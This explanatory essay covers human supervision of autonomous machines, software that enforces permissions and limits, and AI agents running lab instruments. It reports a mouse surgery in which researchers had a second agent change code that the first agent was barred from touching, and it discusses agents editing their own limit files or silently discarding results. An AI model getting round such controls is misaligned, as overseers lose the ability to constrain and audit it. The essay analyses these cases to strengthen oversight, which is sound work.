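# Human oversight of autonomous machines and the software that enforces their permissions and limits

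## Human supervision, permissions and operating limits

Human oversight of autonomous machines means keeping them within limits by approving their actions, watching them, correcting them and, if necessary, stopping them. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes an autonomous machine as one that takes in information through sensors, processes it with control software and acts on the result without further human intervention. The ICRC, which studied civilian robots for lessons about weapons, adds that no clear technical line separates "automated" from "autonomous" machines.

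Laboratories, factories and vehicle fleets now run many machines with nobody approving or watching each action. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, notes that robots have also spread to restaurants, farms and delivery work. As people supervise machines less directly, software takes on part of their work. It checks who may command a machine and what limits the machine must stay within, and it blocks or changes commands that break the rules.

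### What can stop a machine

A scientist at the bench can switch off a laboratory instrument that is heating a sample. If an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps) runs the instrument, the agent can stop it too. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes a specification, still in early testing, that lets agents operate equipment through simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". In one early project, a doctoral student at the University of Washington had an agent watch a reaction that copies DNA through cycles of heating and cooling, and halt it at the right moment. The specification also gives each device a file listing the safety limits that the system will enforce, so a setting beyond those limits should fail, whoever sends it.

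A worker can stop a robot arm in a factory cell by pressing an emergency button. Sensors at the edge of the cell can also stop it without anyone paying attention, as ISHN's *Machine safeguarding for robotics* explains. A light curtain sends infrared beams across the entrance, and its control circuit sends a stop signal when something blocks a beam. A laser scanner triggers a stop when something enters a zone of floor, and a pressure-sensitive mat triggers one when someone steps on it.

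A driverless car entering a junction has no driver to brake. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company's remote staff do not continuously watch any vehicle, and the onboard system can reject their advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that neither its own staff nor an outsider can steer, brake or accelerate a truck remotely. In both fleets, therefore, only the onboard software can reliably stop a vehicle before it enters the junction.

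### Three forms of supervision

A supervisor is a person whose task is to approve, watch or correct a machine's actions while it works. Supervision takes three forms. Under prior approval, a person approves each action before the machine carries it out. Under monitoring, a person watches and can intervene. With on-call help, a person responds only when the machine sends a request.

Monitoring is the most demanding of these. According to the ICRC, a person monitoring a machine must have continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls. Even with all three, people have limited attention and tend to trust the machine too much.

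SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, which is the ability to turn one's attention to a signal when it comes. A person can hear a fire alarm, for example, without having monitored it. On-call help relies on receptivity, though it can look like monitoring because in both cases a person sits at a screen. Tesla's remote staff combine the two. In its reply to Senator Markey, Tesla wrote that they monitor a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when internal software assigns it to them. They therefore do not watch a car before it requests help.

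SAE International also distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a vehicle that is still driving itself, so that it can continue a trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. A remote assistant might look through the cameras of a stopped car, see that the object in its lane is an empty bag, and tell the car to proceed. In remote driving, the person does some or all of the steering, braking or accelerating in real time.

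An operator can remove one form of supervision and keep another. The ICRC describes air defence systems that fire at incoming missiles without prior approval of each shot, while an operator monitors them and can deactivate them. It also describes sentry weapons that find and select human targets autonomously but need a person's prior approval to fire. Waymo has given up both prior approval and continuous monitoring in ordinary driving, but keeps on-call help. May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, combines on-call help with prior approval. Its letter to the senator describes on-call staff who approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Calling a machine "unsupervised" is therefore vague unless the description specifies which form of supervision its operator has removed, and for which actions.

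Companies and critics disagree about how much safety depends on remote assistance. Senator Markey's office, in its *Remote assistance investigation report*, argues that a vehicle with no safety driver needs far stricter safeguards on remote help than one with a person behind the wheel. The companies reply, in effect, that their vehicles are safe without the help. Aurora wrote that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. SAE International's definition is closer to the companies' view, since it treats remote assistance as a way to continue the trip. But a person who tells a stopped car that the object ahead is an empty bag is making a judgement about safety, and could be wrong. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often such judgements matter. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios,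 2026) reported that seven companies answered the senator's questions and that, by his account, none disclosed how often remote staff intervene.

### Permissions, limits and enforcement

A permission is a rule about who or what may give a machine a certain command and under which conditions. An operating limit is a bound on what the machine may do or where it may work, such as a top speed, a temperature or an area.

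Suppose a laboratory lets only trained staff run a heater and limits it to 80 °C. A trained technician can set it to 60 °C. She cannot set it to 95 °C, even though she has permission to use the heater, because that exceeds the operating limit. A visitor cannot set it even to 60 °C, a harmless temperature, because he lacks permission. Promoting the technician would not let her set it to 95 °C. Someone with permission to change the limit would have to raise it first.

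Enforcement software blocks commands that break a permission or limit, or alters them so that they comply. It is separate from the software that plans the action. This separation matters because a planner that has misread a sensor will probably repeat the mistake if it checks its own work. The Model Hardware Standard stores information on safe use, such as limits on a robot arm's speed and angles, as The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* describes. An agent that reads such a limit may still send a command that exceeds it, so the limit is enforced only if something other than the agent blocks the command.

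An interlock is a device or rule that prevents an action unless a condition holds. The standard example is a guard door that lets the machine run only while the door is closed. A light curtain works the same way, but the condition is that its beam is unbroken.

Tesla describes three rules that constrain the staff who operate its vehicles remotely. Staff must pass a hardware-based login check before connecting to a vehicle (a permission), the system restricts speed and acceleration during remote actions (an operating limit), and staff can begin direct input only when the car is stationary (an interlock). Waymo's onboard system likewise rejects a path suggested by a remote assistant if the path is unsafe in current conditions. Because that system also plans the driving, however, its rejections count as enforcement in the strict sense only if a separate component inside it makes the check.

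Some of these mechanisms protect people and others protect property. A safety function, such as stopping a robot when a person comes near, is a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. A temperature limit that only keeps a protein sample from spoiling is an operating limit but not a safety function.

After a command is blocked, the system still has to determine what the machine does next. A machine that cannot continue safely goes to a safe state, which for a heater may be as simple as power off. For vehicles this is usually called the minimal risk condition, though GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a 2026 United Nations drafting change from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Stopping immediately is often the wrong choice. The ICRC points out that it can endanger a car travelling at speed on a busy highway,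 and that an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. In one of SAE International's examples, the vehicle leaves the active lanes before it stops. Reaching a safe state can also depend on working equipment. In another SAE example, the main electrical supply fails and the driving system switches to backup power to reach the minimal risk condition.

An autonomous machine's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is designed to operate. SAE International's definition covers environment, geography, time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Its examples include a vehicle that works only within a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a truck that carries parts by day from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along specified roads. Software can easily test some of these conditions, such as location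 and time of day, but others change from minute to minute. If lane markings fade for a short stretch, a highway system that depends on them may use a digital map or follow the vehicle ahead. If the markings stay hidden for longer, the system has to hand over to a person or, in a more capable vehicle, bring it to the minimal risk condition.

### Why operators remove supervisors

The most obvious reason is labour. Aurora says its remote staff work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days a week and three, for an average of 42 hours. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled day and night takes four employees, before any allowance for holidays or breaks. A company that assigned one such seat to every truck would employ more people than it takes to drive one. On-call help spreads the labour cost across several vehicles. The Chinese robotaxi company WeRide reported 40 vehicles per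 remote operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and its rival Pony AI has 20, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026). The Swedish magazine notes that a higher ratio lowers running costs, and it finds no profitable robotaxi business yet. In Saudi Arabia, however, WeRide still had one operator for every three cars.

Running machines at night adds to the pressure, especially in laboratories, where instruments may stand idle once the staff go home. Anthropic promotes its specification partly as a way to run experiments around the clock. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, describes the goal as microscopes that search for a type of molecule at all hours with no people present. People can also be on duty at night, as at Aurora, which staffs its help desk 24 hours a day.

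The number of machines also limits human supervision. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) estimates that the fleet has since grown to between 4,000 and 4,500. One person could not monitor 43 cars in traffic in the ICRC's sense of the word, and Waymo does not claim that its staff do.

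A supervisor may also react too slowly to help, even if supervision costs nothing. Waymo puts the median one-way delay between car and assistant at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The assistant must then look at the scene and respond, so advice arrives within seconds, while a car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres every second. The ICRC cites air defence systems that shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems. An AI supervisor can also be too slow. Anthropic notes that when devices must run faster than an agent can reason, the agent writes the commands into a code file, which runs without the agent considering each step.

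Removing a human supervisor who could never have intervened in time loses little protection. But if the operator removes the supervisor to save on wages, that person may well have been preventing accidents, and the operator needs evidence that the software prevents them too.

### Three senses of responsibility

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes its automated driving system as "responsible for all real-time driving tasks and decision-making". In such a sentence, "responsible" can mean comparing what the machine is about to do with what it may do. It can also mean having a duty to ensure that this checking takes place and is good enough, or answering for harm by explaining it, paying for it or taking the blame.

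The driver of an ordinary car is responsible in all of these senses, so everyday speech seldom distinguishes them. Automation can separate them. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is running. That person is no longer checking the road but still has the role of driver and the duty that comes with it. Waymo's sentence may be true of the checking, but it does not settle who must make sure that the software drives well, or who answers when a car hits someone.

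In factories, several parties share the duty. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, a law firm's summary, reports that OSHA's guidance places responsibility on the robot's designer or manufacturer, the employer, and the integrator, the firm or person that connects machines and software into a working installation and sets its limits. These parties remain responsible even if a light curtain does all the checking at the entrance to a robot cell. Lawmakers are now dividing up such duties for newer machines. The European Union's Machinery Regulation starts to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027. A draft regulation on automated driving that the United Nations (2026) circulated on 30 July will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

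It is harder to say who is responsible for harm. The ICRC warns of a "moral buffer", in which an operator shifts moral responsibility onto the machine as though it were a legitimate authority. An operator who feels less responsible may still be just as responsible as before. Yet in some cases a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. For example, a driverless vehicle might injure someone when the remote assistant never received a request, the engineer who set the speed limit followed good practice, and the manager had sound reasons to rely on both. For weapons, the states party to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons have agreed that human responsibility for decisions on the use of force "must be retained", however much of the work a machine does. For heaters, robot arms and cars, software can clearly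 take over much of the checking. It is less clear whether the duty to check and the responsibility for harm shift as well, and whether they would then fall on the maker, the integrator, the operator or the few remaining supervisors.

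## How many machines one person can supervise

A company that replaces monitoring with on-call help has to decide how many machines to assign to each person. The number depends on how often the machines need help, how long each answer takes, and how well people perform when almost nothing has gone wrong for hours. Psychologists doubted that people perform well in these conditions long before robotaxi fleets existed.

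### What automation leaves for people

The best-known statement of these doubts is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control. Bainbridge argues that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as possible, leaving operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, such as dealing with faults and other abnormal conditions. These are the hardest parts of the job, and operators no longer get practice for them by doing the routine work.

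Bainbridge argues that operators lose manual skill when they only watch an automated process. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long time only watching, an expert may perform like a beginner again, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators who have not been running the process also lack a detailed picture of its current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who must take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest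 investment in training because people so rarely have to intervene.

Automation is hard to monitor because operators must check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. They cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, only judge whether its results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

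Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and ran no experiments herself. Her argument applies best to people who must take over the controls. Remote assistants do not steer, so fading manual skill matters less for them, but they still see the scene for the first time when a request arrives.

### Watching and taking over

Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This is somewhat too strong, since attention declines gradually and a break can restore it. Norman Mackworth began publishing laboratory studies of this decline in 1948, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. People become less likely to detect brief, occasional targets as a session goes on, and in Mackworth's tests the decline was robust after the first half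 hour. Urging people to be especially attentive made no difference, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced the decline or removed it. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also reduced it markedly.

The time before attention declines varies, and it can be shorter than half an hour. In Rann and Almor's (2025) *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, 123 people detected targets while doing a driving-based tracking task for about 12 minutes. Their performance declined even in that time, but when the decline began depended on the measure and on how fast the targets came. In a survey of driverless taxi test operators reported in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, 43.8% felt bored and tired after an hour of driving.

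Researchers still disagree about why detection declines. People may become worse at telling targets from other events, or more reluctant to report a target when unsure, or they may look away or think about something else. Detection also depends on how rare the targets are. In an experiment from the 1960s that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked at rows of six disks for one that was slightly larger than the rest. The researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2% to 36%. When such rows were rarer, people spotted a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. A reliable machine's faults are rare, so its supervisor is likely to miss a larger share of them.

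After noticing a fault, a supervisor still has to act on it. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested this with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. Software resolved conflicts between aircraft automatically for half the students, while for the rest it only highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict and left the decision to the student. In both groups the software missed six of 30 conflicts. Students with the fuller automation took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the missed conflicts, though the two groups fixed about the same share. The software failed about every 15 minutes, so the students were reminded not to trust it completely more often than supervisors of a more reliable system would be.

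A driver who takes back control of a moving car faces the same problem at speed. The driving dataset *ViE-Take* defines take-over reaction time as the time from the car's request until the driver presses a button on the steering wheel. A driver can press the button before understanding the traffic, which is one reason the dataset also records whether drivers were ready to take over. Remote operators also face network delay. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Cummings and others, who argued that it would be unsafe to ask a remote operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds, and that operators should take over only below about 10 mph or after the vehicle has pulled onto the shoulder.

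### Approving one action after another

Lapses of attention can be dangerous even when a machine needs prior approval to act, because a person who isn't paying attention can still click "approve". The best measurements of this come from software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its users for permission before it runs commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

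Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

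The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, and an engineer working on a live database might read requests more carefully. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Anthropic published the study to support replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the true refusal rate could be well above 13.6% and such approval would still not be a reliable safeguard.

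Many users had already stopped answering permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. But when the agent presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They evidently read the plans, though they may reject one because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

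### The fan-out formula

If people do answer properly, one person can handle a number of machines that Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) at Brigham Young University call fan-out. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* calculates it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend with the machine to bring its performance back up.

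Imagine that a person has just finished helping one robot. That robot can run unattended for its neglect time, so the person can use this time to help other robots, each of which takes one interaction time. The number of other robots is therefore the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the original robot gives the total:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Olsen and Goodrich reach the same result in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* by calculating the share of a person's attention that each robot takes up. A full cycle is the neglect time plus the interaction time, and the robot needs the person only during the interaction time. If that is a quarter of the cycle, one person can handle four robots.

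Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine runs for 119 minutes between requests and a person needs 1 minute to answer each one. Fan-out is then 119 / 1 + 1 = 120 machines, and a fleet of 1,000 machines keeps 1,000 / 120, or about 8.3, people busy on average. If a person must instead approve each action in advance, and a machine works for 50 seconds between actions that each take 10 seconds to check, one person can handle only six machines.

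The formula is exact only for identical machines that work independently. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others.

Neglect time also depends on the operator's choices. A company that lets performance drop further before anyone steps in gets a longer neglect time and a higher fan-out, even though the machine is no better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down has the same effect, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A ratio such as 40 robotaxis per person therefore means little unless the reader also knows what standard of service the company accepts.

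### Waiting, switching and simultaneous requests

A person who supervises exactly as many machines as the formula allows is busy every minute, so any irregularity leaves a machine waiting. Suppose the 1,000 machines in the example send requests at random moments and the answers vary in length. Under a standard formula for call centres (also an illustration here), if 8.3 is rounded up to nine people, about three-quarters of requests wait, and the average wait is just over a minute. With twelve people, fewer than one request in five waits, and the average wait falls to about three seconds.

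Requests that arrive together are a bigger problem. If all 1,000 machines request help within ten minutes and each request takes one minute to handle, 100 people are needed to finish the work in those ten minutes. Nine people would need almost two hours. A power cut or network failure that stops many robotaxis at once could cause such a surge, which can't be predicted from the average workload.

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) choose the number of remote staff based on the probability that work will exceed their capacity. In their model, even one car can create a burst of work. When it nears a situation it may not be able to handle, software simulates several ways the scene could develop and sends these to many people at once, so that their instructions are ready before the car arrives. Daw and colleagues still find remote support substantially more efficient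 than a safety driver in every car.

The formula also has no separate term for switching between machines. Crandall and colleagues describe an interval when a robot's performance keeps falling while a person works out what it is doing. If an assistant in the example needs an extra minute to understand each scene, the interaction time doubles to two minutes and fan-out drops from 120 to about 60.

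Colley and colleagues had 23 people with no experience of remote control guide simulated cars through roadworks. One to four cars sent requests for help at the same moment, and participants had 120 seconds to deal with all of them. As the number of cars rose from one to four, average workload rose from 5.5 to 9.5 on a 20-point scale. Participants also missed more requests and left cars waiting longer. Network delay, which the simulation left out, would probably make the task harder.

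Experiments disagree about whether the formula gives too high or too low a number. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* found that performance in a simulated search task levelled off at about eight robots. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. It explains the gap by distinguishing how long a robot can actually work alone from how long the person thinks it can. Someone who underestimates that time checks on the robot too early and has less time for the others.

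By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found in mathematical analysis and simulations that the largest manageable team was always at least as big as fan-out. The result depended on the order in which the person helped the robots and on variation in neglect and interaction times. Both findings can be right if the simulated supervisor follows a good schedule and real people misjudge when each robot needs attention. The experiment with people is the better guide for staffing.

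### Better displays, training and lighter workloads

People who want to keep supervisors can reply that many of these failures come from badly designed jobs. The evidence for better displays is fairly good. Colley and colleagues found that guiding a car by choosing among paths the system suggested produced an average workload of 6.1, compared with 9.7 for drawing a path with the mouse. Cars also spent less time waiting. However, suggesting paths works only if the software can already find a suitable one but is too uncertain or lacks legal permission to take it. It helps least when the software cannot work out what to do, which is when a person's judgement matters most.

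Vibration can help too. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, found that people monitoring a vehicle for hazards rated their awareness higher with vibration cues than with a screen alone, and their workload did not rise. But the awareness scores are self-ratings, and each person monitored one vehicle rather than a fleet.

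The evidence for limiting workload is more mixed. In the air traffic experiment, students who rated their workload one point above their own average on a ten-point scale were 1.75 times less likely to fix a conflict the software had missed. Fatigue had a similar but weaker link. These are correlations, and an earlier study by the same group found no effect of workload. The evidence for breaks is stronger because researchers have tested them directly. Too little work also causes problems, so a company cannot solve the problem just by giving each person fewer machines.

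Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Because unforeseen faults can't be simulated, she also wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems. Most of the recent experiments studied students or novices for a few hours at most, which is too short to test whether such practice preserves skill through months of uneventful work.

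Bainbridge argued that a process whose failures can develop within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She did not think better training or displays would be enough. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

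## Permissions for AI agents that run laboratory instruments

Laboratory instruments can run overnight, when no one may be there to approve their commands. Human approval is also unreliable during the day, as most testers in the coding-agent experiment approved the dangerous command they were shown. A laboratory that gives an AI agent control of its equipment therefore needs software that checks each command against rules people set beforehand. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard is a prominent recent attempt to provide such software, and several early users have reported results.

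### From a device manual to an enforced limit

Laboratory devices tend to have their own programming interfaces, and connecting them usually takes specialists weeks or months. The Model Hardware Standard gives each device a driver, software that translates between a computer and the hardware. The driver accepts read commands, such as "get temperature", and write commands, such as "set temperature". Laboratories can use Anthropic's standard with other companies' agents as well as its own.

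Safe use also depends on facts that a device's code may not contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. Staff often record these facts in paper manuals or simply remember them. Under the standard, staff write the facts into the driver as plain-language tags or let an agent interview them about the equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a file that lists the device's enforced limits, what the device can measure, and what an agent can adjust.

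Suppose a tag reads "keep this block below 80 °C because the seals soften" (an invented example). An agent can use the reason when it plans an experiment, but the software that enforces the limit needs only the number. If the person who wrote the tag got the number wrong, the software will enforce the wrong limit. QuEra, a quantum computer company that tested the standard, writes in *Holding the Light* (2026) that the standard enforces each device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the AI model.

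An agent can send commands through the Model Context Protocol (a common method of connecting AI models to other software), through a computer's command line, or by writing them into a code file. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and checked through a camera how the beam had moved, to learn how the adjustments worked. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command. Because the script runs without the agent, the agent can't apply the limits it has read. A check in the driver still works, because the script's commands also pass through the driver.

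The specification is not public. Anthropic opened the research preview on 27 August 2026 and plans to release the standard as open source later. The technology company noze, which reviewed the announcement and the pilots in *Model Hardware Standard*, found no official copy on 29 August, and Anthropic does not appear to have released one by early October. Outsiders therefore cannot read its security rules or test whether a driver follows them. Laboratories already had shared standards, including SiLA 2, which dates from 2018. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other*, which relays a report in *Nature*, the new standard differs in that it is meant to connect instruments to AI agents as well as to each other.

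### One command through the check

If an agent running an overnight experiment sends a command to set a heating block to 72 °C, a complete check would have to determine who is asking, what the command would change, whether the temperature is within limits, whether the equipment is ready, whether a person must approve, and what to record. Anthropic has not published the order of its own checks.

Giving an AI agent its own identity lets the laboratory limit the agent's permissions to a particular heater, experiment and night. Letting the agent use the login of the person it works for, such as a technician, is simplest, but the agent would then have all her permissions, including many that the experiment does not need, and the record would not show whether she or the agent sent a command.

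The software next looks up the device and the setting. Drivers that follow the standard make devices easy for agents to find on a network, but an agent that finds a heater doesn't necessarily have permission to use it. Reads are usually safer than writes, so a laboratory might allow every read and list the permitted writes one by one. Some reads have physical effects, though. A plate reader, which measures samples in a tray of small wells, may have to move the tray and shine light on the samples.

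If the agent may change this setting, the software compares 72 °C with the heater's limit of 80 °C. It must check the value that the device will actually receive. Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, lets scientists specify a spin of 15,000 revolutions per minute for five minutes without naming a centrifuge. According to noze, Tetsuwan's software finds a compatible machine on the network and converts the value into that machine's parameters. At the same speed, a rotor with twice the radius exerts twice the force on the sample, so a speed that suits one centrifuge can be wrong for another. Checking moving equipment takes more mathematics, because an arm cannot stop instantly when it reaches its limit.

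A setting within limits can still be wrong at that moment, for example if the heater's lid is open or a robot arm is reaching across it. The software therefore needs fresh readings from other devices as well as the heater. At Janelia Research Campus, where the standard began, the instruments on one microscope keep their current state in a single shared record that any connected program can read. This makes the readiness check easier, provided that the record shows a device as missing when it stops reporting. If the device's last reading stays in place, the software may approve a command based on where the arm was an hour ago.

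Some commands should require a person's approval. The laboratory has to define them by something software can test, such as the device, the size of the change or the first use of a new script. A rule to "ask before anything risky" leaves the agent to decide what is risky. The laboratory also has to decide what the instrument does while it waits for approval, since a sample in a hot block can spoil before anyone answers the request.

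Finally, the software records the command and its result. An investigator reconstructing a mistake would want to know who sent the command, which version of the limits applied, what the sensors showed, who approved it and what the heater then did. The software should also log refused commands, because repeated refusals may mean that the agent has misunderstood the device or that someone has set a limit too low.

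Discarded results belong in the record too. In a pilot at Carnegie Mellon University, an agent measured how a sample's response changed with concentration. The first curve fitted poorly because the highest concentration had saturated the measurement. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre, ran the experiment again and accepted the new result without asking anyone. A chemist might well have done the same. But if an agent can repeat an experiment until the curve looks good, anyone who relies on the final curve needs to know how many earlier curves were rejected.

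### Who may change the rules

An agent that cannot exceed a limit may still be able to raise it. Anthropic's announcement gives no rules for who may change limits, when a person must approve an action or what the drivers should log. Users can write the tags themselves or with help from an agent that interviews them, so an agent may help write the limits that later constrain it. That is probably harmless if someone who knows the device checks the generated file and the agent cannot edit it afterwards. But an agent with command-line access may run on the same computer as the driver, so the laboratory has to store the limits where the agent's account cannot change them.

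A recent experiment on a live mouse shows how a rule against changing code can fail. ynet's *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר; המדענים נאלצו למצוא מודל אחר*, an Israeli news site's account of a report in *Wired*, describes how the biotechnology company Exin Therapeutics had a Claude agent choose a gene therapy for a mouse with epilepsy and inject it into the animal's brain. A veterinary surgeon opened the skull, and the agent then controlled the needle, which delivered 250 nanolitres over about five minutes. The researchers required human approval of the injection plan, fitted an emergency switch that cut power to the robot's motors, and barred the agent from changing the code that ran the equipment.

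During the procedure, a fault in the robot's coordinate system put the planned injection point out of the needle's reach. The agent identified the problem but would not change the code because its instructions forbade it. The researchers had a second AI agent make the change, but nobody had told it that an operation on a live animal was under way.

The mouse survived, and the researchers may have had good reasons for the repair, but the ban applied to only one agent, and changing the code during an operation is dangerous whoever does it. A better rule would stop all people and agents from changing equipment code during a procedure unless the person in charge approves that change. The emergency switch was a stronger safeguard in one respect, because changing the control code cannot restore power that a physical switch has cut.

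Some quantum laboratories have had to deal with this problem because their agents routinely write control code. QuEra's *Teaching AI helpers the house rules* compares an agent to a strong engineer who has just joined the team, and focuses on what should happen before the agent touches the code that controls the company's computers. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* presents a system, developed with the Duke Quantum Center, in which an agent writes its own code for trapped-ion experiments but works behind a hardware safety gate. Such a gate lets the agent change its own program freely without giving it control of the limits.

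A laboratory could apply the same division to people. Operators would start experiments within the existing limits, the scientist responsible for an instrument would change its limits, and agents could only propose changes. The scientist could try a new limit in simulation, then on a cheap test rig, before using it on working equipment. The law might also restrict who may alter a limit file if the file counts as a regulated safety component.

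### What the pilots tested

Carnegie Mellon's pilot is the most direct published test of the standard's protections. The researchers connected a liquid handler (a robot that dispenses measured volumes), a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras, then deliberately created six faults. According to noze, these were a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

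Six successes leave a lot of uncertainty. If the system really misses a share *p* of faults, the chance that it blocks six in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.39:

(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a system that misses up to 39% of faults. This figure assumes that the six faults were a random sample, but the researchers chose them. All six concerned whether the equipment was ready. None involved a setting outside its range, an agent without permission or an attempt to change a limit, so the test provides no evidence about those parts of the check.

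QuEra ran far more trials, but they tested a script written by an agent rather than a permission check. The company's computers control atoms with lasers that must stay at exact frequencies. When a disturbance knocks a laser off its frequency, the machine stops, and an expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore it. A laser can also settle at the wrong frequency and look stable. Claude developed a recovery script by experimenting on a test rig. The script reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and applies a matching recovery. It reports success only if one signal confirms that the laser is stable and a separate measurement shows the right wavelength.

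QuEra then tested the script with no agent running, in 100 trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance. The script restored the laser in 695 of the 700 trials, and the hardest cases took about 10 to 14 seconds. In the other five, it correctly reported that it had failed, and the laser was back on target before the next trial began.

If the trials were independent, the same reasoning as for Carnegie Mellon puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 1.5%. They probably were not independent, because QuEra traces all five failures to a single condition in the test rig, and the failure rate would be higher in a rig where that condition occurred more often. The laser also slipped 43 times on its own during the pilot, in a working laboratory with people walking past, and the script recovered it every time. Those 43 cases are a better guide to ordinary use because nobody selected them, although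 a failure rate of up to 6.7% could still produce 43 recoveries in a row.

Accounts differ on how long QuEra's earlier, hand-written script took to build. QuEra says a team of specialists spent roughly two to three weeks on it. BitMAT's *QuEra automatizza con Anthropic un sistema laser per computer quantistici* gives about three weeks, while noze, drawing on accounts that partners wrote for Anthropic, says four people spent several months. QuEra's own figure deserves more weight. QuEra also says the pilot with Claude took weeks, so the agent may have saved little development time on the first laser.

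The gains were in reliability and later work. According to noze, the old script succeeded only 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. When QuEra had the agent tune the laser for a second wavelength, the agent finished unattended in one night.

Genentech's pilot exposed a problem that an operating limit would probably not catch. The biotechnology company had Claude adjust how fast a liquid handler draws up water and a protein solution. Claude found settings that the company's automation experts considered reasonable, and it recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip. But protein solutions foam, and bubbles make volumes inaccurate and interfere with the sensors. After a bubble error, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. According to Anthropic, staff had to explain that foaming was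 a physical failure, not a software bug. After they told Claude to move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run.

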